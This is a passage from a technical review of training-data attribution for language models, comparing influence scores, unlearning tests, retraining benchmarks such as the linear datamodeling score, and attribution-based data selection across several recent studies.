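The correlation between the two models' influence scores was also surprisingly low, averaging 0.03 when they answered the same slope questions. Cohere trained both models on the same data, so documents that teach a procedure might be expected to help both. Ruis and colleagues interpret the low correlation as a sign that the larger model relies on very different data. It could also mean that the scores are very noisy or reflect accidents of one training run. In the arithmetic experiments by Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, the rankings of individual documents hardly correlated between runs, although the same kinds of text stood out.

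The sample may be too small. If reasoning depends on rare documents that the sample missed, no document in the sample would influence it much, which is close to what Ruis and colleagues found. They reply that the highest-ranked documents are clearly relevant, and that the sample contains answers to many of the reasoning steps but these don't rank highly. They also consider it unlikely that a model would need rare documents to subtract or multiply small numbers.

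The last point is persuasive, but the evidence that the sample contains the answers is uneven. Ruis and colleagues searched part of the sample and found lower-ranked documents with answers to individual steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, but a full answer for only one. For slopes and linear equations, they found answers to only three steps. An answer that isn't in the sample can't rank highly, regardless of how the model arrives at its own answer.

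Redundancy could also explain the arithmetic results. A large corpus probably contains "5 − 3 = 2" thousands of times, so a model that had memorised this result would depend very little on any one document containing it. Similarly, Chang and colleagues found that passages stating very common facts were less likely to reach the top ten. Low influence per document could therefore mean that the model uses a general method, or that it has memorised small sums and combines them.

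Finally, the scores measure the probability of the whole worked solution, not whether the answer is right. Ruis and colleagues tested whether the difference matters by fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on 8,000 examples from the reading-comprehension benchmark DROP. When they removed the 2,000 examples with the most influence on the loss and retrained the model five times, its average accuracy was 38%. Accuracy was 57% after removing 2,000 random examples and 43% after removing 2,000 chosen by gradient similarity. The effect was smaller on RACE, a multiple-choice reading test, where accuracy was 74% after removing the 2,500 most influential of 10,000 examples and 81% after removing 2,500 random ones.

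These results support using the loss for short answers. Answers in DROP are usually a word or a few words, and those in RACE are a single token. A worked solution contains many more tokens, most of which are wording. Suppose a model gives each of five calculated numbers a probability of 99%, and chooses ten times between two equally likely phrases. The phrasing then accounts for more than 99% of the loss on the solution. Documents could score highly because they make those phrases more likely, even if they have no effect on the calculation.

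Relevant documents at the top of the ranking are weak evidence too. Chang and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model solved only 9.7% of simple calculations such as 5 + 5, and 1.6% of arithmetic word problems. Yet the highest-ranked passages for the correct answers generally contained arithmetic or similar word problems, so relevant documents can rank highest even for an ability the model mostly lacks.

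## Treating a general capability as the thing to be explained

Most of the rankings for reasoning started from single questions. To attribute a whole ability, a researcher has to express it as one number that changes smoothly with the model's parameters, because an influence function differentiates that number. Researchers usually start from a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers.

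### Replacing accuracy with loss

The usual benchmark score is accuracy, the share of questions the model gets right. On a multiple-choice question, the model's answer is the option with the highest probability. A tiny change in the parameters shifts the probabilities slightly but almost never changes which one is highest, so the derivative of accuracy is zero nearly everywhere and undefined where two options tie for highest. An influence function with accuracy as its target would therefore give every document in the corpus a score of zero.

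The standard substitute is the loss on the correct answer. Loss and accuracy usually improve together, but they can differ widely on particular questions. Suppose one document raises the probability of the correct answer to a two-option question from 1% to 10%, and another document raises it from 49% to 51% on a different two-option question. The first lowers the loss by 2.30 and the second by 0.04, so the first looks nearly 60 times as influential, even though only the second turns a wrong answer into a right one.

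The loss can also fall on all the options. Suppose a question asks how a girl felt after forgetting her lines in a play, and the options are "She felt embarrassed" and "She felt hungry". Training on more text about people's feelings makes "She felt" more probable, which lowers the loss on both answers by the same amount, so the model's choice stays the same.

A better target for multiple-choice questions would be the margin, which is the log-probability of the correct option minus that of the best wrong one. Any gain that the options share cancels out, and the margin is positive exactly when the model is right. But a large gain on a question where the margin is far below zero would still count for more than a small gain on one where it is near zero.

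### One test and one facet

*Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues, 2026) argues that it is difficult to choose tasks that represent a model's general capabilities. The small arithmetic models described earlier show why. They could solve problems in familiar notation but almost none of the same problems in ordinary English, so a test in notation and a test in English would give very different pictures of their arithmetic. Adding thousands more questions in the familiar notation would make the first test's score more precise, but the test still wouldn't cover problems in English.

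A benchmark is also a poor target if the model can barely do it. Guessing gives 25% on questions with four options. A model that scores 27% on 1,172 such questions is only about 1.6 standard errors above guessing, and it may have no relevant ability. The loss still has a gradient, but the easiest way to lower the loss may be to learn what answers in this format usually look like. Documents that teach the format would then get high attribution scores.

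A model with a low score may still have learned something useful. Nishida and colleagues point out that a model early in training may have acquired some of the abilities a task requires without being able to complete it. An attribution study that follows one benchmark through training would miss these abilities or confuse them with something else.

### Averaging over questions

The simplest way to get a single target from a benchmark's many questions is to average their losses. The gradient of the average loss is the average of the gradients of the individual losses, so any parts that point in opposite directions cancel.

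Suppose a model has two parameters, and the gradients for two questions are (3, 1) and (−3, 1). Their average is (0, 1). The table shows scores for two documents, calculated as dot products with these gradients, ignoring curvature.

| Document's gradient | Score for question 1 | Score for question 2 | Score for the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 3 | −3 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first document affects each question three times as much as the second, but it gets a score of zero because it helps with one question and hurts the other. That score is correct for a researcher who wants to know what lowers the average loss, but misleading for one who wants to know which documents shaped the model's behaviour on these questions. Taking the absolute value of the average doesn't help, since the result is still zero. The researcher would have to take absolute values before averaging,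 which requires a separate gradient for each question.

### Social reasoning in Olmo 3

Matlin and colleagues attributed the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3's performance on whole benchmarks to its pre-training data. They chose four multiple-choice benchmarks that would separate the subject of a question from the kind of ability it requires, and on which the model does better than chance.

| | Reasoning | Knowledge |
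|---|---|---|
| Social | SocialIQA (10,000 questions about everyday situations) | MMLU Social Sciences (3,077 questions) |
| STEM | ARC-Challenge (1,172 science questions) | MMLU STEM (3,018 questions) |

They scored 5.68 million documents. Because they consider scores for single documents too noisy to interpret, they averaged the scores within each of the 576 categories of topic and format. For each benchmark, they then converted the averages to z-scores, which measure how many standard deviations each category is above or below the mean of all 576. These z-scores form the benchmark's profile.

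Matlin and colleagues report that SocialIQA's profile correlated only weakly with those of the other three benchmarks: 0.06 with MMLU Social Sciences, 0.09 with MMLU STEM and 0.22 with ARC-Challenge. Those three had correlations of 0.76 to 0.86 with one another. Ai2 observes that social-science knowledge looked much more like STEM knowledge and reasoning than like social reasoning, so the benchmarks did not simply divide into social and scientific ones.

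For the other three benchmarks, documentation such as technical manuals was the highest-scoring format, while news articles scored consistently low. For SocialIQA, the highest-scoring formats were customer support, FAQs, and question-and-answer forums. Literature as a topic scored above average for SocialIQA but was among the lowest-scoring topics for the other three. Stories as such don't seem to explain this difference, because creative writing was close to neutral.

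The most extreme category combined the topic of literature with the format of customer support. Its documents average 245 words, with a lot of dialogue and many first- and second-person pronouns. Its z-scores were 16.00 for SocialIQA, −7.31 for MMLU Social Sciences, −5.75 for MMLU STEM and −1.92 for ARC-Challenge. Matlin and colleagues describe the negative values as suppression, meaning that the documents' gradients oppose those of the questions. However, a z-score is relative to the average category, so a negative one shows only that the influence was below average.

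This one category accounts for 44% of the variation in SocialIQA's profile, because the squares of the 576 z-scores add up to 576 and 16 squared is 256. Leaving it out would raise SocialIQA's correlations with the other benchmarks to between roughly 0.34 and 0.37. The difference would be noticeably smaller but would not disappear, so Matlin and colleagues are right that one category doesn't explain all of it.

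It is harder to tell whether the profile reflects social reasoning in general or only the SocialIQA benchmark. The other three benchmarks consist of exam-style questions, while SocialIQA describes ordinary people in plain language. Conversational text could strongly influence SocialIQA results by making sentences about people and their feelings more probable, whether or not it helps the model choose between answers. The design can't separate these explanations because it has only one benchmark for each combination of subject and ability. Matlin and colleagues also applied the same process to a wider set of tests, covering social understanding, moral judgement and implied meaning, and report that the contrast held.

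They found that the difference between social and STEM topics was larger for the two reasoning benchmarks than for the two knowledge benchmarks. The largest z-score difference for any topic was 0.91 (literature) in the reasoning pair and 0.63 in the knowledge pair. But since ARC-Challenge's profile closely resembles those of both knowledge benchmarks, this may again mostly reflect how unusual SocialIQA is. Travel and tourism leaned most towards STEM reasoning (−0.67), slightly ahead of science and technology (−0.66), a ranking that is hard to explain by the subject of the questions.

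For each benchmark, Matlin and colleagues also compared the profile of the questions the model answered correctly with the profile of those it answered wrongly. The category of literature and customer support was the most skewed towards correctly answered questions for SocialIQA and ARC-Challenge, but the most skewed towards wrongly answered ones for the two knowledge benchmarks. They interpret such differences as separating the sources of ability from the sources of error. But the questions a model gets right may also be shorter or more simply worded, which can change the gradients too.

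Taking document gradients from the base model and query gradients from the instruction-tuned model can also reverse the sign of a document's score. Suppose a parameter is 4 in the base model and 6 in the tuned one, and 5 would be best for a question. A document that pulls the parameter up would get a positive score under the base model's query gradient, because 4 is too low, but a negative score under the tuned model's, because 6 is too high. Matlin and colleagues calculated a version with the base model's query gradients for calibration, but all their reported profiles use the tuned model's.

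### Testing the profiles with unlearning

To test whether the high-scoring documents matter, Matlin and colleagues used unlearning on the base model. They trained a small LoRA adapter to raise the loss on chosen documents while preserving the model's general ability, merged it into the model, and measured the drop in accuracy on each benchmark. For each of the 24 topics, they compared documents chosen by influence with random documents on the same topic. HCAI-Lab's *Capabilibara* (2026), the team's data page, reports 200 documents chosen by influence and 1,000 chosen at random, with three random seeds for each.

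The table shows the median difference in damage over the 72 pairs. A positive number means unlearning the documents chosen by influence did more damage.

| Benchmark | Extra damage, percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA | 1.60 | 1.3 to 2.2 |
| MMLU STEM | 0.20 | −0.03 to 0.55 |
| MMLU Social Sciences | 0.17 | −0.18 to 0.42 |
| ARC-Challenge | −0.26 | −0.43 to −0.09 |

The 1.6-point effect on SocialIQA is clear but small, at 16 questions in every thousand. The evidence for MMLU STEM is weak, since one statistical test found a significant effect and another did not. MMLU Social Sciences showed no reliable effect. For ARC-Challenge, the documents that supposedly mattered most did slightly less damage than random ones.

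Both sets of documents in each pair come from the same topic, so the comparison tests only whether influence scores find useful documents within a topic. It doesn't test the profiles' broader comparisons between topics, such as whether literature matters more to social reasoning than software does. Testing those would require comparing the damage between topics, which Matlin and colleagues report only as supporting evidence.

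The test also gives influence scores an advantage. Raising the loss on a document moves the parameters along its gradient, so a small step changes a query's loss in proportion to the dot product of the two gradients, which is the quantity influence scores are based on. The tail-patch test steps in the opposite direction and has the same weakness. The advantage is only partial here because the query gradients came from a different model, TrackStar adds its own corrections, and unlearning takes many steps. Even with this advantage, the scores passed clearly on only one of four benchmarks.

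According to HCAI-Lab, the team has since repeated the full unlearning test on two other open models, Comma 7B and DCLM 7B, though the lab's headline result is still the one for Olmo 3. Such repeats are important because the profiles come from a single training run of one model.

### Why unlearning differs from never having seen the data

Unlearning starts from a model that has already learned from the documents, so the result can differ greatly from a model that never saw them. For example, the model can keep the information but stop using it. Deeb and Roger (2024) developed a test for this in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*

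They define a fact as completely removed if the parameters would have been the same had the fact been different. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949, a model with the date completely removed should end up with the same parameters, apart from random variation in training.

Nobody can check this directly, so Deeb and Roger tried to recover the lost facts. They used three unlearning methods, mainly on Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, and tuned each so that the model lost no more than 5% of its accuracy on other material. They then retrained the model on 628 questions about facts it was supposed to have forgotten and tested it on 157 others. The facts, such as the years of unrelated events, were nearly independent, so learning some of them should not have helped with the rest.

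Deeb and Roger found that retraining restored at least 88% of the original accuracy on facts from pre-training, whichever unlearning method they used, so most of the information was still in the parameters. A model that had never seen the facts could not have recovered them this way. They also found signs that tests using facts from fine-tuning overstate how thoroughly unlearning removes facts from pre-training.

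These results concern facts, and the test is hard to extend to skills. Deeb and Roger removed skill-based questions from one of their datasets because the method needs questions where learning one answer doesn't help a model answer the others. Practising some algebra problems teaches a model to solve others, so if it recovered its ability in algebra, the skill might still have been there or the model might have learned it again.

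If unlearning mainly suppresses an ability, the fall in accuracy shows that training against certain documents can disrupt the ability, not that the model learned it from them. The fall can also be larger than the documents' own contribution, because training a model against 200 conversations may damage what it learned from millions of similar ones. A model trained without those 200 would still have learned from the others, so if the others teach the same skill, leaving out the 200 could have almost no effect.

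### An internal component as the target

Another approach replaces the benchmark with a part of the model whose role is known. Kowal and colleagues did something similar for fine-tuning, using directions that represent traits. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) applied the idea to pre-training in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*.

Their main target was the induction head, a type of attention head (one of the parts of an attention layer). If token A was followed by B earlier in a passage and A appears again, an induction head makes B more probable. Researchers had already linked these heads to in-context learning, a model's ability to use patterns in its prompt.

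Chen and colleagues measure how well a head does this job with a function f that can be differentiated, and use only the head's own parameters, φ. Up to its sign, the score of a training example z is

∇_φ f ᵀ H_φ⁻¹ ∇_φ L(z)

where H_φ is the curvature for those parameters, estimated with EK-FAC. The target is much more precise than a benchmark score because f measures one known operation.

They tested the scores by retraining Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters. For each model, they scored all the training text from the period when the heads form. They then repeated that part of the training with the same random seeds and data order, either ignoring the gradients of the highest-scoring examples or adding extra copies of those examples. They changed at most 10% of the examples. Ignoring the high-scoring examples delayed or weakened the heads' development, and duplicating them made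 the heads form sooner. The same changes to random examples had little effect.

Many of the high-scoring examples were very repetitive, including XML, LaTeX, database records and a meaningless string that repeated the same few characters. This makes sense for a component that continues repeated patterns, but a search for text about any recognisable skill would probably have missed these examples. Chen and colleagues also had another language model describe the patterns and write code to generate similar text. The generated text made induction heads form faster in models of several sizes.

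The heads eventually formed and reached similar strength with or without the high-scoring examples. Chen and colleagues conclude that these examples change how quickly the heads develop, while whether the heads eventually form depends on the training data as a whole. In the smallest model, the top 10% of examples accounted for up to half of the total positive influence. Yet the heads still strengthened noticeably in a run that ignored a random 95% of the examples.

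The link to a general capability is less certain. In-context learning improved when the heads formed sooner and got worse when Chen and colleagues held them back, which they regard as causal evidence that the heads support it. But the changes to the data could have affected in-context learning as well as the heads, since repetitive text might improve it through other parts of the model. Ruling this out would require changing the data while keeping the heads the same.

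Restricting the calculation to one head's parameters also leaves out the components that head depends on. An induction head relies on an earlier "previous-token" head, which records what came before each token. A document that improved the earlier head could help the induction head form without the calculation counting its contribution. Chen and colleagues studied previous-token heads separately, with similar results.

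Retraining was too expensive for models of 1 and 7 billion parameters, so the researchers only calculated scores and examined the top examples. The method also requires knowing which component is relevant and what it does. Researchers know this for pattern copying, but no one has identified a comparable component for reading comprehension or algebra as a whole.

### Measuring influence without a task

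Nishida and colleagues avoid choosing a task at all. They measure how far each training example moves the model towards the parameters it has at the end of pre-training, θ*. If a step changes the parameters from θ to θ + Δ, its contribution is the fall in squared distance:

‖θ* − θ‖² − ‖θ* − θ − Δ‖² = 2Δᵀ(θ* − θ) − ‖Δ‖²

Suppose a model has one parameter, which starts at 0 and ends at 10. A first step of 2 reduces the squared distance to the final value from 100 to 64, so it contributes 36. A first step of −1 would increase the squared distance to 121, so it would contribute −21. Over the whole run, the contributions add up to the squared distance between the starting and final parameters.

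Nishida and colleagues divide each training step's contribution among the examples in its batch and estimate the results from saved checkpoints, so they don't need to retrain the model. They applied the method to 18 training runs of Pythia models ranging from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Each run had 154 checkpoints, and some runs differed only in their starting parameters or the order of their data.

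For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the average contribution was largest around step 40,000 of 143,000. Until about step 70,000, almost every example moved the model closer to its final parameters, but by the end 8% to 10% moved it further away. The average contribution fell late in training partly because of how contribution is defined. In the one-parameter example, a step of 2 contributes 36 at the start but only 4 when the parameter is at 8, because little distance to the final value remains.

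Nishida and colleagues also compared equal samples from 26 subjects. In the first half of training, a large share of the examples with the lowest contributions came from science and computing. Later, these subjects became more common among the examples with the highest contributions, while books and literature became more common among those with the lowest. The shift was broadly similar across the 18 runs, so it probably doesn't depend on one ordering of the data.

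The early part of this pattern is less reliable than the later part. The method treats every example between two checkpoints as if the model had trained on it at the first checkpoint, and it assumes plain gradient descent. Nishida and colleagues found that, in their smallest model, the correlation between this approximation and the exact contributions was 0.62 early in training, 0.81 in the middle and 0.95 late.

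The measure lets researchers compare data throughout pre-training without finding a test that suits both a model early in training and a finished one. But moving closer to the final parameters need not improve any ability. In the earlier example of a model whose guess is a + b, suppose training ends at a = 4 and b = 0. A step from a = 1 and b = 3 to a = 2 and b = 2 reduces the squared distance from 18 to 8, but the guess is 4 before and after.

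The final parameters also include the errors and biases the model has learned, so a document that taught it a common misconception can make a positive contribution. Because the measure combines everything the model learned, a high score for scientific text late in training doesn't show whether that text improved the model's reasoning, its knowledge of science or only its ability to predict the format of scientific papers.

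## Testing the scores by retraining and by choosing data

Influence scores predict how a model would change if its training data changed, so the most direct test is to change the data, retrain the model and compare the result with the prediction. A single pre-training document has too small an effect to measure this way, so researchers remove large parts of the data and check whether the scores predict which retrained models do better on a query.

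### The linear datamodeling score

The standard version of this test is the linear datamodeling score. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, calculate it in four steps:

1. Draw many random subsets of the training data, usually all of the same size.
2. Train a new model on each subset and record its loss on the query.
3. Predict each loss by adding up the scores of the examples in the subset.
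4. Find the rank correlation between the predicted and actual losses, and average it over many queries.

A score of 1 means the predictions rank the models in exactly the right order, and a score of 0 means the ranking is no better than chance.

Suppose a corpus has four documents, and an attribution method estimates that A, B and C lower the loss on a query by 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, while D raises it by 0.1. The table compares the method's predictions with invented results for training on each of the six pairs of documents.

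| Documents | Predicted fall in loss | Actual fall in loss | Predicted rank | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.8 | 0.45 | 1 | 3 |
| A and C | 0.7 | 0.7 | 2 | 1 |
| B and C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 2 |
| A and D | 0.4 | 0.4 | 4 | 4 |
| B and D | 0.2 | 0.2 | 5 | 5 |
| C and D | 0.1 | 0.1 | 6 | 6 |

The method goes wrong only for A and B together. They contain much of the same information, so training on both helps less than the sum of their scores implies. For n subsets, the rank correlation is 1 − 6S/(n³ − n), where S is the sum of the squared differences in rank. Here S is 4 + 1 + 1 = 6 and n is 6, so the correlation is 0.83. Dividing all the method's estimates by ten would not change the correlation, because it depends only on their order.

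Random differences between training runs limit the highest possible score. If the choice of subset accounts for a tenth of the variation in the losses and chance accounts for the rest, even perfect predictions of the subset's effect would have a correlation of about 0.32 with the measured losses. Training nine models on each subset and averaging their losses would raise this to about 0.71 but take nine times the compute. MAGIC's near-perfect scores came from tests that fixed the starting parameters and the data order, which removes this random variation.

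The test is also less reliable with fewer subsets. Useless predictions typically produce a correlation of about 0.3, positive or negative, with 12 subsets, and still about 0.1 with 100. Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) note in *DATE-LM* that the test takes hundreds of retraining runs, and they call it infeasible beyond fairly small language models. Training the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on 100 random halves of its corpus would take more than six years on the hardware that trained the original.

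Retraining on random halves of a redundant corpus would be a poor test even with unlimited hardware. In the earlier example, 1,000 documents demonstrate a skill, and a model can learn it from any 50 of them. Nearly every random half contains between 450 and 550 of these documents, so every model learns the skill and their losses on it differ only by chance. No attribution method could score well on this test, even one that had correctly identified all 1,000 documents.

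### Training with and without one property

Sindlinger and colleagues used far fewer runs by removing something specific. They chose four features of English grammar that a filter can find:

- quantifiers after "there", as in "There are few cars" but not "There are all cars"
- reflexive pronouns, as in "The boy hurt himself" but not "The boy hurt herself"
- word order in questions, as in "Which girls ran?" but not "Which ran girls?"
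- polarity items, which are words that need a negative or similar context, as in "I'm not playing anymore" but not "I'm playing anymore".

For each feature, the researchers trained one model on the whole corpus and another, with the same starting parameters, on the corpus without the sentences that contain the feature. They tested both models on pairs of sentences like those above and kept the pairs for which only the full model picked the correct sentence. The removed sentences appear to explain the full model's success on these pairs, so a good attribution method should rank those sentences near the top.

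The ranking covered a sample of 5 million sentences. Each sentence's score was its influence on the correct test sentence minus its influence on the incorrect one. Subtracting cancels much of the influence that a sentence has on both, for example because it is also about boys or injuries.

The GPT-2-type models were trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens of openly licensed text. The table gives the results for the largest model, with 356 million parameters. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. The last three columns show how many of the ten highest-ranked sentences, on average, contained the feature.

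| Feature | Accuracy, full data | Accuracy, feature removed | K-FAC | TrackStar | Gradient similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" | 98.1% | 91.3% | 86% | 78% | 77% |
| Polarity items | 86.0% | 54.0% | 51% | 45% | 35% |
| Word order in questions | 58.7% | 44.5% | 50% | 15% | 37% |
| Reflexive pronouns | 75.0% | 49.9% | 30% | 20% | 12% |

K-FAC did best on all four features, though the result for polarity items comes from only 33 pairs. BM25, the word-matching search, found reflexives in 100% of cases and did about as well as K-FAC on questions, but it did worse on the other two features.

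BM25's perfect result is largely due to the test's design. Sindlinger and colleagues identified reflexives by searching for specific words, and the paired sentences differ only in a reflexive, so any sentence containing "himself" counts as a success. K-FAC may have succeeded for a similar reason. At least 96% of the reflexive sentences it found contained the same pronoun as the test sentence. A model that had learned the general rule could also have drawn on sentences with other reflexives.

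The results for the smallest amount of training data make this more concerning. With 68 million tokens, removing the reflexives slightly improved accuracy, from 58.1% to 61.7%. Only the full model was right on 276 pairs, and only the filtered model was right on 312, so most of the 276 probably reflect chance. Yet K-FAC found reflexives much more often in models trained on few tokens than in the largest one. Its success rate was therefore higher where there was little sign that the model had learned anything about the rule from the removed sentences.

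Many of the other highly ranked sentences contained part of the relevant pattern. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" might help a model predict "The boy hurt himself" because "his" also agrees with "boy". Sindlinger and colleagues count such sentences as indirect evidence for the feature. This is plausible, but they didn't test it by removing the sentences and retraining.

In practice, a researcher may not have an incorrect counterpart to subtract. Ranking training sentences by their influence on the correct sentence alone worked nearly as well for quantifiers and questions, but much worse for reflexives and polarity items.

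### The same test for facts

To test facts, Sindlinger and colleagues used multiple-choice questions about relations such as a country and its capital. They counted a fact as learned if the model ranked the correct answer first under all three wordings of the question. They considered only facts whose two names appeared together in at least ten training sentences. For the facts the full model had learned, they removed every sentence containing both names, and sentences containing just one if that name was fairly rare.

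A model trained on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia had learned 659 of the 3,221 facts that met the condition. The filtered model still got 398 of these right, along with 158 that the full model got wrong. Some of the gains may come from removing competing answers. For example, without "Warsaw" in the training data, "Prague" has one fewer competitor as the capital of the Czech Republic. Some of the 398 facts may have survived because the filter missed some ways of naming a person or place, or because a model can sometimes produce the right answer from general associations.

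The attribution test therefore covered the 261 facts that only the full Wikipedia model had learned, and 52 such facts for the model trained on openly licensed text. For the Wikipedia model, on average at most 26% of the ten highest-ranked sentences contained both names, and for the other model at most 35% did. TrackStar did slightly better than K-FAC on this test. These figures are far above chance, since each fact appears in a tiny share of sentences, but most of the top-ranked sentences did not contain the fact.

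For the Wikipedia model, 66% of the sentences in K-FAC's top ten contained only one of the two names. About 22% had no main verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute these to scaling all gradients to the same length, which gives a name more weight in a very short sentence.

All these results come from one random seed per amount of training data, and from models much smaller than those in current use. The filters also made mistakes. In a hand-checked sample, the filter for questions found only 62% of the sentences it should have. The test also requires a property that a filter can detect in specific sentences, which is a larger obstacle to repeating it for a general capability. Solving equations, for example, may not depend on any such property.

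### Removing a category without estimating influence

Each of these comparisons between two models measures a causal effect without using influence scores. For many purposes, that effect is what a developer needs to know. For example, removing reflexives from the largest corpus lowered accuracy on reflexives by 25 points.

Linguists have used the same approach to test whether a model needs direct examples of a construction to learn it. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, Misra and Mahowald removed phrases such as "a beautiful five days" from a training corpus and found that models still learned the construction, apparently from related ones. Patil and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for a range of grammatical features, using 83 million words of Wikipedia. Oba and colleagues, however, inserted invented words into the training data and found that models learned from direct examples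 but not from indirect ones. The models in the other two studies may therefore have relied partly on word combinations that the filters left in the data.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) applied this approach to hazardous biology by filtering text on the subject out of the pre-training data and training models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Filtering greatly reduced the models' knowledge of the hazardous material, with no measurable loss in unrelated abilities. The models were also resistant to learning the material later, during fine-tuning of up to 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of relevant text. They could still use the information when it appeared in the prompt.

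That resistance contrasts with unlearning, after which a little retraining restored most of the lost facts. The resistance is strong evidence that the unfiltered models' knowledge of the subject came from the kind of text the researchers removed. The experiment also avoids most of the difficulties of influence functions. It needs no Hessian, it captures the joint effect of redundant documents, and it can use accuracy as its measure because the measure doesn't have to be differentiable.

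Comparing two models in this way doesn't show which of the removed documents mattered or why. The removed text may differ from the rest in length, style and difficulty as well as subject. A second comparison, with the same amount of random text removed, separates the effect of the category from the effect of having less data, but it doesn't control for these other differences. Hazardous biology is also a fairly well-defined subject, whereas a developer who wanted to remove the sources of arithmetic would have to decide whether to remove recipes, sports results and computer code.

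Someone also has to think of a category before testing it, and few people would have proposed the database records that Chen and colleagues linked to pattern copying. Trying every category would take many training runs. Removing each of the 576 combinations of topic and format used for Olmo 3 in turn would take 576 runs, and removing every pair would take another 165,600. Influence scores would be worth computing if they could reliably narrow these to a few good candidates.

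### Whether small models can stand in for large ones

Retraining becomes practical if small models respond to changes in the data the same way large ones do. Khaddaj and colleagues tested this by training language models of 40 to 760 million parameters on ten different datasets. Six came from single sources, such as Wikipedia, and four from methods that select useful text. They measured each model's loss on six test sets and checked whether the datasets that were better for the small models were also better for the largest.

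Khaddaj and colleagues found that losses for models of 57 million parameters generally correlated strongly with those for the largest models, although training the smaller models took 175 times less compute. The gap in compute is so large because they increased the training data in proportion to the number of parameters. The smaller models had about 13 times fewer parameters than the largest and also saw about 13 times less text.

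The smallest models, with 370 times less compute, were less reliable. Their losses tracked those of the largest models on four test sets, but only poorly on SQuAD and TriviaQA, which ask factual questions. Most individual questions in HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, showed a strong correlation between small and large models, but many in SQuAD did not.

On HellaSwag and another reasoning test, small models' losses indicated which datasets would suit the largest model, even though the small models chose answers no better than chance. This supports using loss as a target for an ability that is only beginning to form.

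But the ten datasets differed far more from one another than a corpus differs from the same corpus without one document. With only ten points, one or two unusual datasets can also produce much of a correlation. And the largest model here has fewer parameters than most models in the influence studies. Studies of individual documents found less agreement between model sizes. Influential sequences changed with model size in the study by Grosse and colleagues, and the scores from Ruis and colleagues' two models hardly correlated. Small models may therefore be a reasonable guide to which broad kinds of data help, but a poor guide to which individual documents do.

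Khaddaj and colleagues also tested whether attribution scores from a small model predict how a large one responds to retraining, but only for image networks. On ImageNet, attribution scores from the largest network had a linear datamodeling score of 0.21, and those from networks as small as a thousandth of its size still had 0.19. The difference is small, but both figures are low, which Khaddaj and colleagues attribute to the limits of current methods and to chance differences between runs. They warn that better methods might depend more on model size.

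### Choosing pre-training data

Scores that predict retraining poorly might still be useful for selecting data, since a developer needs only a dataset that works better than the alternatives. An early attempt to select data this way used datamodels, from which the linear datamodeling score takes its name. A datamodel predicts a trained model's loss on a query from which examples were in the model's training set. The linear version assigns each example a weight and adds up the weights of the included examples to predict the loss. Researchers can find the weights by training many models on random subsets and fitting a regression, or estimate them from gradients with a method such as TRAK.

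*DsDm* (Engstrom, Feldmann and Mądry, 2024) used datamodels to select pre-training data. It calculated the datamodel weights with a small model and picked the text that those weights predicted would be most useful for a chosen task. According to Matlin and colleagues, research from this period on models of up to 1.7 billion parameters found that selecting text for its similarity to a reference corpus did no better than random selection. Text that a developer considers well written is not necessarily the most useful for training.

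Khaddaj and colleagues repeated the DsDm procedure with models of different sizes. They trained a 760-million-parameter model on data selected from a pool of 160 billion tokens. It did much better on SQuAD and on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, than a model trained on a random selection. The gain began to shrink when the model used to calculate the weights had about a quarter of the larger model's training compute. Models with 175 times less compute had worked well for comparing whole datasets, so selection seems to need a closer match in size. These tests also favour selection, because the weights targeted the tasks used to test the model and the only comparison was with random data.

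Jiao and colleagues compared attribution with ways of selecting data that need less compute. They took a 1-billion-parameter model after 10,000 and 30,000 steps of pre-training and used each method to select web text, with LAMBADA as the target. They then trained the model on the selected text for 200 more steps and tested it on seven other tasks, such as science questions and common-sense reasoning. The table shows the average accuracy.

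| Method | After 10,000 steps | After 30,000 steps | Relative compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 46.7% | 49.8% | 1 |
| Word matching (BM25) | 47.5% | 50.3% | 1 |
| Representation similarity | 47.5% | 50.2% | 4.3 |
| Classifier for educational value | 47.7% | 50.6% | 1.07 |
| Gradient similarity | 47.6% | 50.3% | 11 |
| MATES | 47.8% | 50.1% | 1.13 |

MATES trains a small separate model to predict influence, which takes much less compute than calculating a gradient for every document. MATES was slightly better than the other methods at the earlier point, but the classifier, which doesn't use the model being trained, was best at the later one. Gradient similarity required 11 times the compute of random selection and did no better than BM25 at the later point.

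The differences between the methods are too small to rank them with confidence. Their lead over random selection is also partly due to tuning. Jiao and colleagues added random noise to every method's scores to keep the selected text varied, and the table shows each method at its best noise level. Some attribution methods did worse than random selection at other levels. But the test lasted only 200 steps, and Jiao and colleagues point out that gradient similarity and MATES can adapt as the model's needs change, which could give them a larger advantage in a full training run.

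Fine-tuning produced a similar result. Jiao and colleagues used each method to select instructions for fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for a particular benchmark. LESS had beaten random selection in its original tests, but here the model trained on its selection scored 60.0% on MMLU, compared with an average of 60.2% for three random selections. A weighted form of representation similarity led to a score of 62.4% with about half the compute. The random selections differed by up to 1.5 points, so a single comparison of this kind can easily mislead.

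Attribution had a clearer advantage in tracing facts. Jiao and colleagues replaced names in the supporting text with related but incorrect ones, such as "Google" for "Microsoft", so that searching for matching words would help less. For a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, the top 50 results from gradient similarity then included 49% of the supporting examples, compared with 31% for BM25, a keyword search method. But with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, representation similarity did as well as gradient similarity.

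Attribution methods did reasonably well at finding fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless ones until the harmless data included polite refusals of unsafe requests. The methods then confused the refusals with the unsafe examples, while the best specialised safety classifiers were almost unaffected. As with the reflexives, the rankings seem to depend heavily on what the texts look like.

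### The case for attribution as a guide to pre-training

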